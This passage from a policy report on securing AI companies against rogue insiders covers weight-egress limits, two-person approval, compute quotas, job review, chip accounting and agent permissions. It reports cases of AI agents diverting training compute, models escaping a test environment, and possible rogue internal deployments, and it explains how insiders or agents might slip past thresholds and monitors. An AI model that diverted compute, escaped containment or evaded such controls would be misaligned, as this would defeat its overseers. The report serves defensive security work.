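Narrow tools protect the weights only if one person can't quietly rewrite the tools. In May 2025 Anthropic said it required extra reviews for some changes to its most sensitive code, made programmers sign their changes cryptographically, and made named teams responsible for critical parts. To save time, it used Claude to help review routine changes, especially in less sensitive files. That is a reasonable compromise for minor edits, but someone who tampered with Claude might also weaken code review.

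Exceptions to access controls are the clearest sign of trouble. Engineers who find the approved tools too slow will ask for direct access for a week, and that access may never be revoked. A company must track these exceptions to know how many people can copy its model. Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining tasks.

### Requiring a second person

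Engineers still need fuller access for some work, such as moving a model to a new data centre or repairing a damaged checkpoint. A company can require two-person approval for this work. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, published with the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, includes two-person approval among more than 100 security controls. The "3" refers to Anthropic's own scale of safeguards, which is different from RAND's SL3.

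At Anthropic, an employee who needs the weights must first prove their identity with a physical security key, then give a reason. A second person must approve the request when the employee makes it, and the access expires automatically after a limited period. The key makes a stolen password much less useful, the reason gives the approver something to check, and the time limit prevents old permissions from piling up.

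Thiergart and colleagues suggest dividing the secret needed to unlock the weights between two people, so that neither can unlock them alone. A written policy can't provide the same protection, because a rogue employee will ignore it. The researchers also want one of the two people to be a "custodian" from the company's most thoroughly vetted group. The two-person rule must cover the people who run the approval system, who could otherwise change the software and approve their own requests.

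The best-known precedent comes from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Edward Snowden, a contractor who helped run its computer systems in Hawaii, copied a huge number of secret documents and gave them to journalists, who began publishing them in June 2013. Later that month the agency's director, Keith Alexander, told Congress that it was introducing a two-person rule for system administrators. The American military already used a similar rule for nuclear weapons. In August Alexander said the NSA also planned to cut about 90% of its roughly 1,000 system administrators, mostly by automating their work.

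The NSA struggled to carry out the changes it had announced. In 2016 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that the agency still hadn't fully introduced technology to oversee privileged users or effectively reduced their number. That August the FBI arrested Harold Martin, another contractor, who had taken secret material home for about twenty years and had continued after Snowden's disclosures. Investigators seized about 50 terabytes of data, though not all of it was necessarily secret. The NSA had a great deal to lose and thought its two-person rule was worthwhile, but nobody outside the agency knows how many thefts the rule has prevented.

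The burden on an AI company is mostly the approvers' time. If employees make 100 requests a day and each takes five minutes to assess properly, approvals take more than eight hours. The company will also need a way to act in emergencies. Under the official US guidance that Thiergart and colleagues build on, organisations should consider the danger of delay when safety requires an immediate response, and should rotate approvers so that pairs are less likely to collude.

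Inattentive approvers are probably a bigger danger than dishonest ones, so the security team should review how people approve requests. Warning signs include approvals given within a few seconds, two colleagues who always approve each other's requests, one-word reasons such as "debugging", and a rise in emergency overrides.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected network in a given time. This makes large models harder to steal because they take longer to send out. A model with one trillion weights takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, if each weight needs one byte. Dividing the number of bits by the speed of the connection gives the time needed to send the model out.

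| Limit on outgoing data | Time to send 1 terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |
| 400 kilobytes per hour | 285 years |

Compression shortens these times, and limits on outgoing data do not stop someone with physical access to the machines.

Whether a limit is low enough depends on how quickly the company notices a theft. xAI says it found Li's alleged copying after 17 days. A limit of 1 megabit per second would have kept most of a 1-terabyte model inside for that long. Google took about 18 months to notice Ding's uploads. A thief limited to 170 kilobits per second could remove the whole model in that time, so Google would have needed a much lower limit to keep most of it inside.

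The 400 kilobytes an hour in the table is RAND's example of a limit for a sealed research server. RAND also suggests that approved researchers could each have a quota of 1 gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 accounts at most. One person would need 83 years to extract a terabyte within that quota, but 50 accounts together could do it in 20 months. RAND's other example, a total limit of 1% of the weights per year, is much safer. For a 1-terabyte model, it allows 10 gigabytes a year for everyone combined, while the 50 quotas allow 600 gigabytes.

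RAND's experts disagreed strongly about whether it is practical to limit how fast data can leave a secure server. Some thought a company could do this without much harm to legitimate work, while others thought the limits would be both ineffective and very disruptive. How practical they are probably depends on the work. A researcher may need only a few charts and tables from each experiment, but a large group of AI agents produces far more data. If a thousand agents each write 1,000 tokens per second, at four bytes per token, they produce 32 megabits per second. A limit high enough to allow all that text would also let a thief copy the model out in about three days.

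Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their limits work only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave the enclave. To reduce that output, they suggest deleting the model's intermediate reasoning before its answers are sent out, or sending out only results and high-level plans and leaving the detailed work to less capable models outside.

A strict bandwidth limit is harder to maintain when training spans several data centres, because the sites have to exchange updates to the model, usually every few seconds. Even one terabyte a day would require an average of 93 megabits per second, which is enough for a thief to copy out the whole model in a day. Thiergart and colleagues would require staff to move such large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted drives. They admit that this might make some distributed training infeasible, and they ask for better ideas.

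In 2025, Anthropic introduced what it called preliminary egress limits, which restrict data leaving its systems. Its systems can block unusual traffic that might contain weights. To set the limits, the company had to find out where its data normally went, which also made suspicious traffic easier to detect. Anthropic expected to lower the limits until it would be very difficult to remove a model before anyone noticed. It gave no figures, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would have taken.

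Companies can test a limit on outgoing data by trying to send out a harmless file as large as the model. If the file gets through or nobody investigates, the limit has failed. Day to day, the security team should be able to explain nearly all outgoing data. A steady flow that belongs to no known project deserves investigation even if it never exceeds the limit.

### Encrypting the weights while the model runs

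Companies can encrypt weights when they store them and when they send them between machines. But ordinary hardware has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and the machine's administrators may then be able to read them from its memory. Confidential computing uses hardware that keeps data encrypted while it is in use, so that even the administrators cannot read it.

In a typical design, the chip sends cryptographic proof of its identity and of the software it is running. A separate server checks both against an approved list and sends the decryption key for the weights only if they are on it. The chip decrypts the weights internally and encrypts anything sensitive before sending it elsewhere.

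This protects the weights from many people who have no reason to read them, including cloud suppliers' staff. That matters for a company like Anthropic, which rents computing power from its competitors. It doesn't protect the weights from anyone who can add software to the approved list, so changes to the list need two-person approval.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was a good next step, but it was not yet ready for everyday use in mid-2024. More than 20 experts later ranked it the fourth-highest priority in *AI Security Priorities*. They gave eighth place to a related idea, a tamper-proof hardware module for storing and using weights.

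Current chips don't fully protect the weights. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor to keep other software out of their memory, so a flaw in that processor could expose the weights. Commercial chip makers also don't claim to protect against physical attacks. And the chips can't prevent someone from extracting data by combining permitted operations. Researchers have designed a system, Ascend-CC, that doesn't rely on the main processor and checks the order of operations. But new security features take years to reach a finished chip, so AI companies have to ask for them long before they need them.

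Confidential computing also makes faults harder to fix, because engineers can't look inside a crashed job's memory. It is unclear how much the harder debugging and the extra hardware would cost a large company. IAPS's *After Mythos* proposes that the US government and industry run a small pilot to find out.

The server that supplies the keys keeps records that show whether the system is working. It should never give a key to a machine that failed its check, runs software with a known flaw, or is in a debugging mode that exposes its memory. If engineers regularly need exceptions to this rule to keep the product running, administrators can probably still read the weights.

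### Keeping logs that administrators cannot alter

Without logs, a company may never learn that someone copied its model weights. Logs don't prevent copying, though, and they are little use if the thief can edit them. System administrators often run the machines that keep the logs, so an administrator who copies a model may also be able to delete the evidence.

From SL2 upwards, RAND requires logs that people can add to but not edit, and at SL4 it also requires hardware protection for those logs. One common method links each entry mathematically to the one before it, so that any later change can be detected. The company should also send a copy of each entry directly to a separate system run by people who have no access to the weights. An administrator would then need help from another team to hide their actions.

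Logs are cheap to store but take time to read. Google had a record of Ding's uploads but did not look at it until he had aroused suspicion in other ways. Anthropic reported in 2025 that it collected security events centrally, analysed them automatically and sent alerts about anything unusual. It also used decoys, such as fake files or machines. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open a decoy, so almost any access to one is suspicious, which can save investigators a lot of work.

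Thorough logging also reduces researchers' privacy, since the logs show what they worked on and when. Companies can limit the intrusion by logging access to the weights in detail and other work less closely.

Missing or late log entries are a warning sign, such as an hour with no entries or a skipped number in the sequence. A company should also compare the log with other records. If the storage system sent out the weights 41 times in a week and the log has only 40 entries, someone needs to track down the unlogged transfer.

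### The work towards SL5

In a 2024 report, RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that developing the most advanced measures might take about five years. Sella Nevo, the report's first author, proposed a national programme to reach that level faster in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to prepare the industry for SL5. That May, it had around 40 people and wanted to make SL5 possible for American AI companies within three years, according to its co-leader (Thiergart, 2025, in *Security*). By March 2026, its technical team had 100 members and it had published its draft standard. The group thanked OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, among others, for contributing, though they don't necessarily endorse everything in the draft. The group is now prototyping mock SL5 data centres with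 leading AI companies, according to MATS, a research training programme.

The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. Its draft assumes an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts who have years to work and up to $1 billion to spend. Researchers would work in windowless, shielded rooms without phones or other wireless devices, and at least two authorised people would have to be present at all times.

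Thiergart and colleagues say that SL5 is mainly for companies close to fully automating AI research, and OpenAI expects to do that by 2028. If both forecasts are right, companies may have models that can improve themselves before they have the security designed to protect them. Government guidance is also at an early stage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a first draft of its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* in July 2026.

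A company can reduce the risk from a lone employee before it reaches SL5. Shielded rooms and special chips mainly help against governments. RAND thought most companies could, within about a year, centralise their copies of the weights, reduce the number of people with access and adopt safer interfaces. Anthropic's 2025 measures include some of these steps, but they were not intended to stop insiders who could already get access to the systems that process weights.

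### Why secret methods are harder to confine

An insider who can't copy the weights may still take the company's training methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adapts RAND's levels to these secrets, which include new techniques and practical knowledge about building better models. A company can lock its weights in a few central places, but its methods are spread across code, documents, messages and researchers' memories. An employee can reveal a method in conversation or by letting someone see a screen.

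Egress limits are almost useless against leaks of written notes. A page of notes takes up about 3 kilobytes, so even a limit of 400 kilobytes an hour would let out more than 100 pages in that time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also worry about accidental leaks, such as a researcher revealing too much at a conference.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mainly recommend compartmentalisation, so that fewer people know a complete method and fewer machines store one. At the highest security levels, this could mean isolated offices and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. These rules would disrupt daily work more than rules about weights do, because researchers can use a model without seeing its weights but can't improve a method they know nothing about. They accept that a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its methods only at level 2.

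*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report from November 2026, cites five people familiar with the matter who said that staff had warned about poor security for years. According to the report, OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, where anyone with access could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The company had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. Some employees concluded that managers cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

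OpenAI replied that it kept much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository did not contain model weights or other critical details of its models. It had also restricted access to sensitive research. The two accounts are compatible, because the employees complained mainly about code and research, while the company's reply was partly about weights. AsiaOne also reports that in August a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure. The move came before the company found the recorder in its conference room, and suggests OpenAI already thought its defences needed a lot of work.

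AI agents have made wide access more dangerous. The size and complexity of OpenAI's repository may once have discouraged thieves, but an agent can now search it for them. Internal AI tools can also find information that an employee wouldn't know where to look for. According to a court filing, Alfozan used one to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and which of them were likely to meet Saudi ministers. Companies that relied on secrets being hard to find now need to restrict who can open them.

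If a company can't protect its model weights and its training methods equally, it should usually protect the weights first, because a lone thief who stole only the methods would still have to train a model. A rival company or a government might prefer the methods, because it has the chips to use them and they would also help it build its next model.

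## Limiting who can start or change a training run

An employee could train an unauthorised model on the company's own chips without copying any weights out of the building, so limits on copying won't stop them. The company also has to control which jobs its computers run, who can change those jobs and how much computing power each person can use.

### How a job gets its chips

Researchers at a large lab usually start training by submitting a job to a scheduler, rather than logging in to a machine and starting it by hand. A job consists of a program and a request for chips, and the scheduler is the software that decides which jobs run, when and where. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes how this worked on two Meta clusters with about 16,000 and 8,000 chips. The scheduler limited each project to a quota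 of chips and ranked jobs by factors such as how long they had waited. It assigned all of a job's chips at once, because the parts of a training job have to work in step. Each job saved its checkpoints to separate storage, where they remained after the job ended.

An agent with an employee's credentials can submit a job in the same way. The company can place controls at every step.

| Step | Controls the company can place there |
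|---|---|
| A person or agent submits code | Identify who is asking, record the purpose, check that the code matches a reviewed version |
| The scheduler checks the request | Enforce quotas, hold large or sensitive jobs until a second team approves |
| The scheduler assigns chips | Keep the most capable models off machines meant for small experiments |
| The job runs | Compare the chips it uses with the request, stop it if necessary |
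| The job saves its results | Register any new weights and restrict who can use them |

These controls cover only jobs that go through the scheduler. Administrators may be able to use servers directly, and some teams may rent extra chips through cloud accounts. If a company's rules and records don't cover these other routes, it controls only part of its computing power.

### Quotas for people and projects

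Suppose a company has 5,000 researchers and 100,000 of Nvidia's newer chips. It reserves 50,000 chips for a few large training runs, divides 30,000 among 200 research projects and leaves 20,000 for individual experiments. Each researcher gets an average of four chips for individual experiments, or 672 chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) a week. At the 10^15 useful operations per second assumed earlier, a run of 10^23 operations takes about 27,800 chip-hours, so one researcher would need more than nine months to complete it on a personal quota.

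Project quotas leave more room for abuse. Each project has 150 chips, so a member who took all of them could finish the same run in eight days. The other 24 members would find their jobs stuck in the queue and would probably complain, though perhaps not during a holiday. If the company also limited each person to a fifth of the project's chips, the run would take more than five weeks.

Quotas are simple to enforce, but they can waste chips. *DeepShare* (2026) studied a university cluster of 219 chips, where 12 groups had fixed monthly quotas. At busy times, the quotas kept jobs waiting while other chips sat idle, and over a week the chips used an average of only 19.8% of their computing capacity. Meta's clusters also had quotas, but Kokolis and colleagues report average utilisation of 83% and 85%. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because a scheduler can count a chip as in use when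 it is doing very little. Meta's scheduler could also interrupt a job after two hours to make room for a more important one, which makes it safer to lend out idle chips.

An AI company could lend chips on the same terms. It should count borrowed chips towards the limit above which a job needs approval. Otherwise, a rogue employee could get thousands of chips on a quiet weekend without anyone's agreement.

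Hardware can reinforce the quotas. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests grouping chips into small pods with slow connections to the outside. Chips in different pods then can't exchange updates fast enough to train one large model together in the usual way. If the company grouped its 20,000 chips for individual experiments into such pods, someone who got hold of several hundred would struggle to use them for a single run. But the company could no longer easily lend those chips to a large project.

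When quotas stop working, the list of permanent exceptions grows, or the same person keeps appearing as a user of several projects' chips.

### Which jobs need a second team's approval

The company could have a second team approve every job, but research would nearly stop. Meta's larger cluster received about 7,200 jobs a day. At the same rate per chip, the company in the example would receive 45,000 jobs a day, or nine per researcher. If each job took five minutes to review, reviewing them all would take about 470 people working full time.

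Most of these jobs are small. Kokolis and colleagues found that over 90% of jobs at Meta needed less than one eight-chip server, and that these jobs together used less than 10% of chip time. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) reports a similar pattern on an 800-chip Japanese cluster that one project used to develop medical language models. Jobs on 17 or more servers made up 3.3% of the total and took 73.3% of chip time. A company can therefore cover most of its computing power by reviewing a small share of its jobs.

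The threshold for review should depend on total chip-hours, because a job on a few chips can use a lot of compute if it runs for a long time. This also limits the number of reviews. The company has 2.4 million chip-hours a day, so at most 86 jobs a day, on average, can use 27,800 chip-hours each.

| Approval threshold in operations | Chip-hours | Most jobs per day above the threshold | Full-time reviewers at 30 minutes per job |
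|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 278,000 | 9 | 1 |
| 10^23 | 27,800 | 86 | 6 |
| 10^22 | 2,780 | 864 | 54 |
| 10^21 | 278 | 8,640 | 540 |

A threshold of 10^22 operations looks reasonable for this company. It equals about four weeks of one researcher's quota, or $11,000 of computing at the rental price assumed earlier, so most experiments would go ahead without delay. The company would need at most 54 reviewers. If a few large runs take half the chips, the other jobs would need at most 27 reviewers, and probably far fewer, since many jobs will be much larger or much smaller than the threshold.

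The scheduler should add up related jobs before comparing them with the threshold. A run can be split into several jobs even when nobody is trying to evade the threshold. Meta's scheduler, for example, ended every job after seven days, so a longer run appeared as several jobs. The company could total the chip-hours for each person, project and starting model over the previous four weeks. If many totals fall just below the threshold, somebody should find out why.

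No size threshold will catch every dangerous job, because a small amount of training can change a strong model. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as generating text. A model that uses 100 billion weights per token would need about 6 × 10^18 operations to train on ten million tokens, or less than two chip-hours. That much training can noticeably change how a model behaves, including what it refuses to do. The average job in the example uses more than 40 chip-hours, so a threshold low enough to catch such a small job would also catch a large share of ordinary experiments.

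The company therefore needs a separate rule requiring approval for any job that changes the weights of its most capable models, however small the job. Approval should also be required for any automated loop in which a new model starts training its successor without a person deciding to go ahead, since that is the beginning of the self-improvement the rule is meant to prevent. Researchers could still experiment freely on older and smaller models.

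This rule would burden the teams that work on the best model every day. Much of their work consists of small, frequent jobs. Konishi and colleagues' project, for example, moved from large jobs to jobs on 3 to 16 servers as it went from initial training to fine-tuning. The second team could approve a two-week plan that names the people, the starting model, the kinds of data and a chip budget, then let jobs within the plan run immediately. If 40 of the 200 projects worked on the best model, the reviewers would see about four plans per working day, few enough to read properly. They should refuse to renew vague plans such as "improve reasoning", which could cover almost anything.

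The approvers shouldn't report to the manager whose run they are judging. The scheduler has to enforce their decision, and any edit to its quotas or its list of approved jobs must also require a second person's agreement.

### Checking the code that runs

Approving code offers little protection if someone can change it afterwards. The company can compute a fingerprint of the approved version, a short string that changes if anyone alters even one character of the code. The scheduler then compares it with the fingerprint of the submitted code and rejects the job if they differ. Meta's scheduler could already run automatic checks before and after each job, which the company used to look for faulty hardware. Other companies could add a fingerprint check before each job.

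The fingerprint should cover everything that shapes the new model, including the settings, the list of training data, the starting weights and any program that scores the model's answers. A reviewer who reads only the main program would miss a harmful change to the data.

Large runs need this protection every time they restart, which happens often. Kokolis and colleagues found that jobs on 1,024 chips failed after 7.9 hours on average, and they projected 1.8 hours for jobs on 16,384 chips. A 30-day run on 16,384 chips would therefore restart about 400 times. Nobody would read 400 approval requests carefully, so a run should restart automatically if its fingerprint is unchanged and wait for approval if anything has changed.

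Engineers sometimes have good reason to change a run under way, for example when the model stops improving. The company can limit such changes to a few named people, who must each get a second person's agreement. Without such a rule, somebody with ordinary access to a team's code can interfere for weeks, as the intern at ByteDance allegedly did.

Reviewing all experimental code would be impractical because researchers may rewrite it several times a day. The company can leave most of it unreviewed if that code runs only on machines without access to the best models. Shared code needs stricter review because one bad change can affect hundreds of jobs.

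AI now writes much of the code, so people can't read all of it. In its February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lists monitoring of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) and of its staff's use of its coding agent. The report covers harm caused by the model and leaves out deliberate harm by people, but the same monitoring might catch a rogue employee if they can't switch it off or work outside it.

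Clymer and colleagues recommend that companies inspect training data and check experimental code for signs of sabotage. They also say developers shouldn't rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems. A practical compromise is to have AI screen every change and people read the changes that affect the monitors, the scoring programs or the launch of a large run.

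### Recording who started a job and why

The record for every job should name a person responsible for it, even if an agent or an automatic process submitted it. The record should also give the job's purpose, starting model, data and expected chip-hours, and say where the results will go.

The company has to collect this information at the start, because working it out later may be impossible. *OmniPilot* (2026) examined the scheduler records of 500,000 jobs on a shared research cluster. The records showed how busy the chips were and how each job ended, but not which model it ran. The researchers could identify only 903 jobs that seemed to use vLLM, a common program for running language models. They chose not to search the users' scripts because of privacy concerns. Such records would be of little help to an investigator looking for a secret run.

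A rogue employee can lie about a job's purpose, but investigators can compare the stated purpose with what the job did. If a job described as a test of data-loading software runs for six days and saves new weights, the description is clearly wrong. Lazy entries are a more common problem. The purpose field is useless if half the staff write "test", so the company should reject entries that don't name an experiment or project.

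Shared credentials also make logs less useful, because nobody can tell from them which user or program did something. OpenAI had given many research workloads the same credential for a service that supplied software packages, and removed it from new workloads in July 2026. Jobs that belong to a former employee are another bad sign, since nobody is responsible for them.

The company can also use the records to trace a model's ancestry. Every set of weights should have a record of the job that made it and the weights that job started from. If the company finds an unauthorised model, it can look for other models trained from those weights or on text the model generated. A weights file with no recorded origin needs immediate investigation.

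### Accounting for every chip

Job records show only what people told the scheduler, so the company also needs to compare them with what the chips did, much as an accountant checks a firm's books against its bank statements. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls a version of this "compute accounting". Under an agreement to limit AI training, a data centre's operator would keep a registry of workloads and show that a large enough share of its chip-hours had not gone into a large training run.

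A company looking for a rogue employee needs more precise accounts of its computing use. In the example, 1% of a day's computing is 24,000 chip-hours, almost enough for a run of 10^23 operations, so accounts that cover 99% of the chip-hours could miss such a run nearly every day. The company should check each of its 12,500 servers separately. Each should always be running a recorded job, idle or under repair, and a server listed as idle shouldn't be drawing full power.

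Failed jobs will leave many untidy records, but they use little computing time. Konishi and colleagues report that 16.9% of jobs on their cluster failed and used only 0.3% of chip time. Investigators can therefore start with the largest unexplained blocks of chip-hours and skip most of the failed jobs.

An approved job that is doing something other than what was approved is harder to notice, but unusual patterns of use can help reveal it. On the Japanese cluster, the typical job on one or two servers kept its chips less than a quarter busy, because many of these jobs prepared data or tested models. The typical job on 17 to 32 servers kept them 98.4% busy. A small job that runs at full load for several days is therefore unusual enough to ask about, though it may be legitimate.

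For a stronger check, a separate team can repeat part of a job from a saved checkpoint and see whether it gets the same result. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes these partial re-runs to confirm that a declared job took place. Repeating 1% of the company's computing would take 1,000 chips, so the team should focus on jobs that involve the best models.

Electricity meters can provide evidence of a training run that doesn't depend on the scheduler or its administrators. In most large training runs, the chips repeatedly calculate and then exchange results, which gives their power use a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests a method that looks for this rhythm. In simulations where nobody tried to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of runs at sites that claimed only to be running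 finished models, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. This required at least two meter readings per second. Only one of eight ways of hiding a run defeated the method over short periods, and over a full day it still detected at least 87% of the runs hidden that way.

These results come from simulations, and the method is designed to catch a dishonest operator, not a dishonest employee. It would be most useful at a site that only serves customers, where any training is suspicious. At a research site that trains models all day, the meter can't show which runs the company authorised, and a small unauthorised run would probably go unnoticed among the others.

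Chip accounting shouldn't be the only source of alerts. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that firewall alerts first led Alibaba researchers to notice an agent diverting chips during training, and that they then matched the alerts with their training logs. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on 19 July 2026 led the company to discover that its models had left a test environment, after staff had missed the significance of earlier signs. Both alerts came from systems designed to catch intruders, so the security team and the people who manage the chips need to see each other's records.

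### Stopping a run at once

Anyone who finds a run they can't explain should be able to pause it without first tracking down its owner. Pauses are cheap enough that the company can let many people order them. A half-hour pause on 1,000 chips costs about $4,000 at the rental price assumed earlier, including the work lost since the last hourly save.

OpenAI's experience shows why staff need a clear rule for when to stop a run. On 27 June 2026, three weeks before the alert that exposed the July incident, another alert led responders to agents misbehaving in the same kind of test. OpenAI says the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. The company has since decided that responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

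Thirty minutes is short compared with the days a large run takes, but long enough to retrain a strong model on a small amount of data, or for agents to attack another system. OpenAI wants the most severe alerts to eventually trigger an automatic shutdown, which would cause more unnecessary stops.

A suspicious job that has been stopped must not restart automatically. Meta's scheduler automatically restarted jobs that failed because of faulty hardware, and one job on 1,024 chips restarted 35 times and interrupted other jobs 548 times. If a guard only cuts the power to a suspicious job, similar software may treat this as a fault and restart it elsewhere. The stop command should also cancel the job's approval, suspend the credentials of the person and agents behind it, and lock any weights it has saved. Investigators will need those weights, so nobody should delete them immediately.

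Restarting a training run should be harder than stopping one. Someone who didn't start the run should have to approve the restart, even if a senior executive requests it.

### Agents acting for an employee

All of these controls are harder to apply now that one person can direct many AI agents. If an agent uses an employee's credentials, reviewers can't tell from the logs whether the employee or the agent submitted a job.

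After studying Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR judged it plausible that the companies' internal agents were both able and inclined to launch a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents working by themselves without anyone knowing (*Progress Report*, 2026). An outside tester from METR found weaknesses in Anthropic's controls on its agents, including broad permissions and unmonitored cloud jobs, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026). In May 2026, the tester thought the models were still too bad at key steps to do meaningful damage, but newer models are more capable. A rogue employee could also make up for some of an agent's failings by directing it.

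Each agent should have its own identity, linked to its task and the person who started it. Under the rule of least privilege, it should have only the permissions it needs for that task, and these should expire when the task ends. For example, an agent that fixes errors in a data-processing program doesn't need permission to start training jobs. An agent that helps run experiments could be allowed to submit small jobs on older models but have no access to the best one.

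Compute limits have to apply to each person and all their agents together. Suppose each of the 5,000 researchers runs 20 agents, and every agent gets a researcher's quota of 96 chip-hours a day. The agents could then request 9.6 million chip-hours a day, four times what the company has. A researcher's agents should share that researcher's 96 chip-hours, and any agent that starts others should have to give them part of its quota. The quota should also cover the chips that run the agents, because a thousand agents need at least 200 chips just to write text.

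The company's total chip-hours limit how many jobs can exceed the size threshold, so the maximum number of reviews for those jobs would stay the same even if agents submitted ten times as many jobs. Requests to change the best models could still multiply, so the company should limit how many each person's agents can make. Agents must not approve one another's requests, because one employee's agents could then both make and approve a request.

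Narrow access rights will annoy researchers, because their agents will stop overnight to ask for permission. Many researchers will want to give an agent every right it might need. The company can reduce this temptation by preparing standard sets of rights for common tasks and keeping staff on duty to grant extra rights quickly. It should also keep a record of the instructions each employee gives to agents, so that after an incident investigators can check whether the employee ordered the forbidden run or the agent started it on its own.

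Pistillo and colleagues argue that US government agencies should treat AI models with sensitive access as insiders. They want agencies to define in advance which behaviour disqualifies a model, and to revoke its access and hold a formal review if it behaves that way. The same would make sense at an AI company, but the company may also have to suspend the right of an agent's owner to start agents, so that the owner can't immediately replace a suspended agent with another.

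*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, a 2025 paper by Clymer and colleagues, makes the most direct recommendation about computing power. The paper, which came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants, recommends that companies have robust tools to detect agents "egregiously misusing compute", whether for training, experiments or running models on a large scale. These could include monitoring and limits on the computing power for each experiment. The tools should work even against models that try to defeat them, unless there is strong evidence that the models are trustworthy. Companies should also have a plan for restricting suspicious agents and, if necessary, shutting them down.

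The recommendation is sound but leaves the hardest decisions to the companies. It gives no figure for how much computing power is too much, and its emphasis on large-scale misuse could lead a company to overlook brief retraining of a strong model. It also mainly addresses misbehaving agents. A human insider may know how the detection tools work or even help run them, so a company that follows the recommendation still has to prevent the people being monitored from controlling those tools.

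Clymer and colleagues want these tools in place by the time agents automate most of a company's research and engineering, a stage the leading companies seem to be approaching. They estimate that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. A company that started when the paper appeared in 2025 would be ready in 2027 at the earliest.

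## Screening staff, monitoring them and hearing their objections

Some people need access to a company's weights and chips, however tightly the company restricts it, so the company has to judge whether to trust them. Martin and Mercer divide personnel security into measures taken before trusting someone, measures taken while that person has access, and foundations such as leadership and culture. Much of the limited evidence on these measures comes from nuclear sites and intelligence agencies, where insiders have been a concern for decades.

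### Before someone joins

An employer can check an applicant's identity, qualifications, work history and criminal record, hold a security interview, and search public information about them. These checks are good at exposing lies, and can catch someone who uses a stolen identity, as North Korean IT workers have done, or hides a connection to a rival company.

Background checks can't detect a decision that the applicant hasn't made yet. Martin and Mercer report that most known malicious insiders decided to do harm only after joining. In the US Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged In Plot*, prosecutors alleged that Saudi officials approached people already working at Twitter, who then looked up users' private information for them.

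Psychological tests don't solve this problem. Martin and Mercer say that narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism are associated with a slightly higher risk of insider behaviour. But even if a trait doubled the risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000, all but one of every 5,000 people with that trait would stay loyal.

Nuclear security scholars Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan collected past failures in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014). One of their lessons is that an organisation shouldn't expect background checks to solve its insider problem. In a Belgian case that supports this, a man who had passed a security check worked at the Doel nuclear plant for about three years, then left in 2012 to fight with extremists in Syria.

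Screening is still worth doing because it is cheap and stops crude infiltration. An AI company should repeat it when someone moves into a job with access to the weights, since the original check may have been for a much less sensitive one.

### While they have access

After hiring someone, a company can limit their access, monitor their use of its systems, train managers to notice problems and give colleagues a way to report concerns. Automated monitoring is best at detecting changes, such as when an employee suddenly downloads thousands of files from another team's project. It is much worse at detecting abuse that resembles the person's normal work.

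A theft from a Russian nuclear plant illustrates this weakness. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at the Luch plant near Moscow, stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in small amounts over several months. The total stayed within the losses that the plant considered normal, and the police caught him by chance. An AI company that sets its alarms only for large or sudden transfers could miss a slow theft in the same way.

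Colleagues can notice things that software can't, but they often explain them away. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow from 1985 to 1994, paid $540,000 in cash for a house on a salary of about $70,000. He passed two lie detector tests while spying. Bunn and Sagan discuss Bruce Ivins, the US Army scientist who, the FBI concluded, posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Ivins had emailed a colleague about his paranoid thoughts in 2000, yet he kept his access to anthrax for years. People hesitate to report a colleague who may only be ill or unhappy, and each may assume somebody else is dealing with it.

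In 2005 the US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University studied 49 cases in which insiders had sabotaged computer systems. In 92% of them, the sabotage followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal or a dispute. The study didn't count the many people with grievances who did nothing, so it doesn't show that most people with a grievance are dangerous. But it suggests that handling complaints fairly improves security, and managers can do that without deciding who is a suspect.

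In the same study, 59% of the saboteurs had already left the organisation at the time of the attack. A company should therefore cancel a leaver's credentials, and those of their AI agents, as soon as the job ends. It should also check what they copied in the months before they resigned. xAI says it found Li's alleged copying in a log review two weeks after he resigned. An exit interview can remind honest people what they may not take, and a leaver who is angry may say so.

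### What an insider-risk team does

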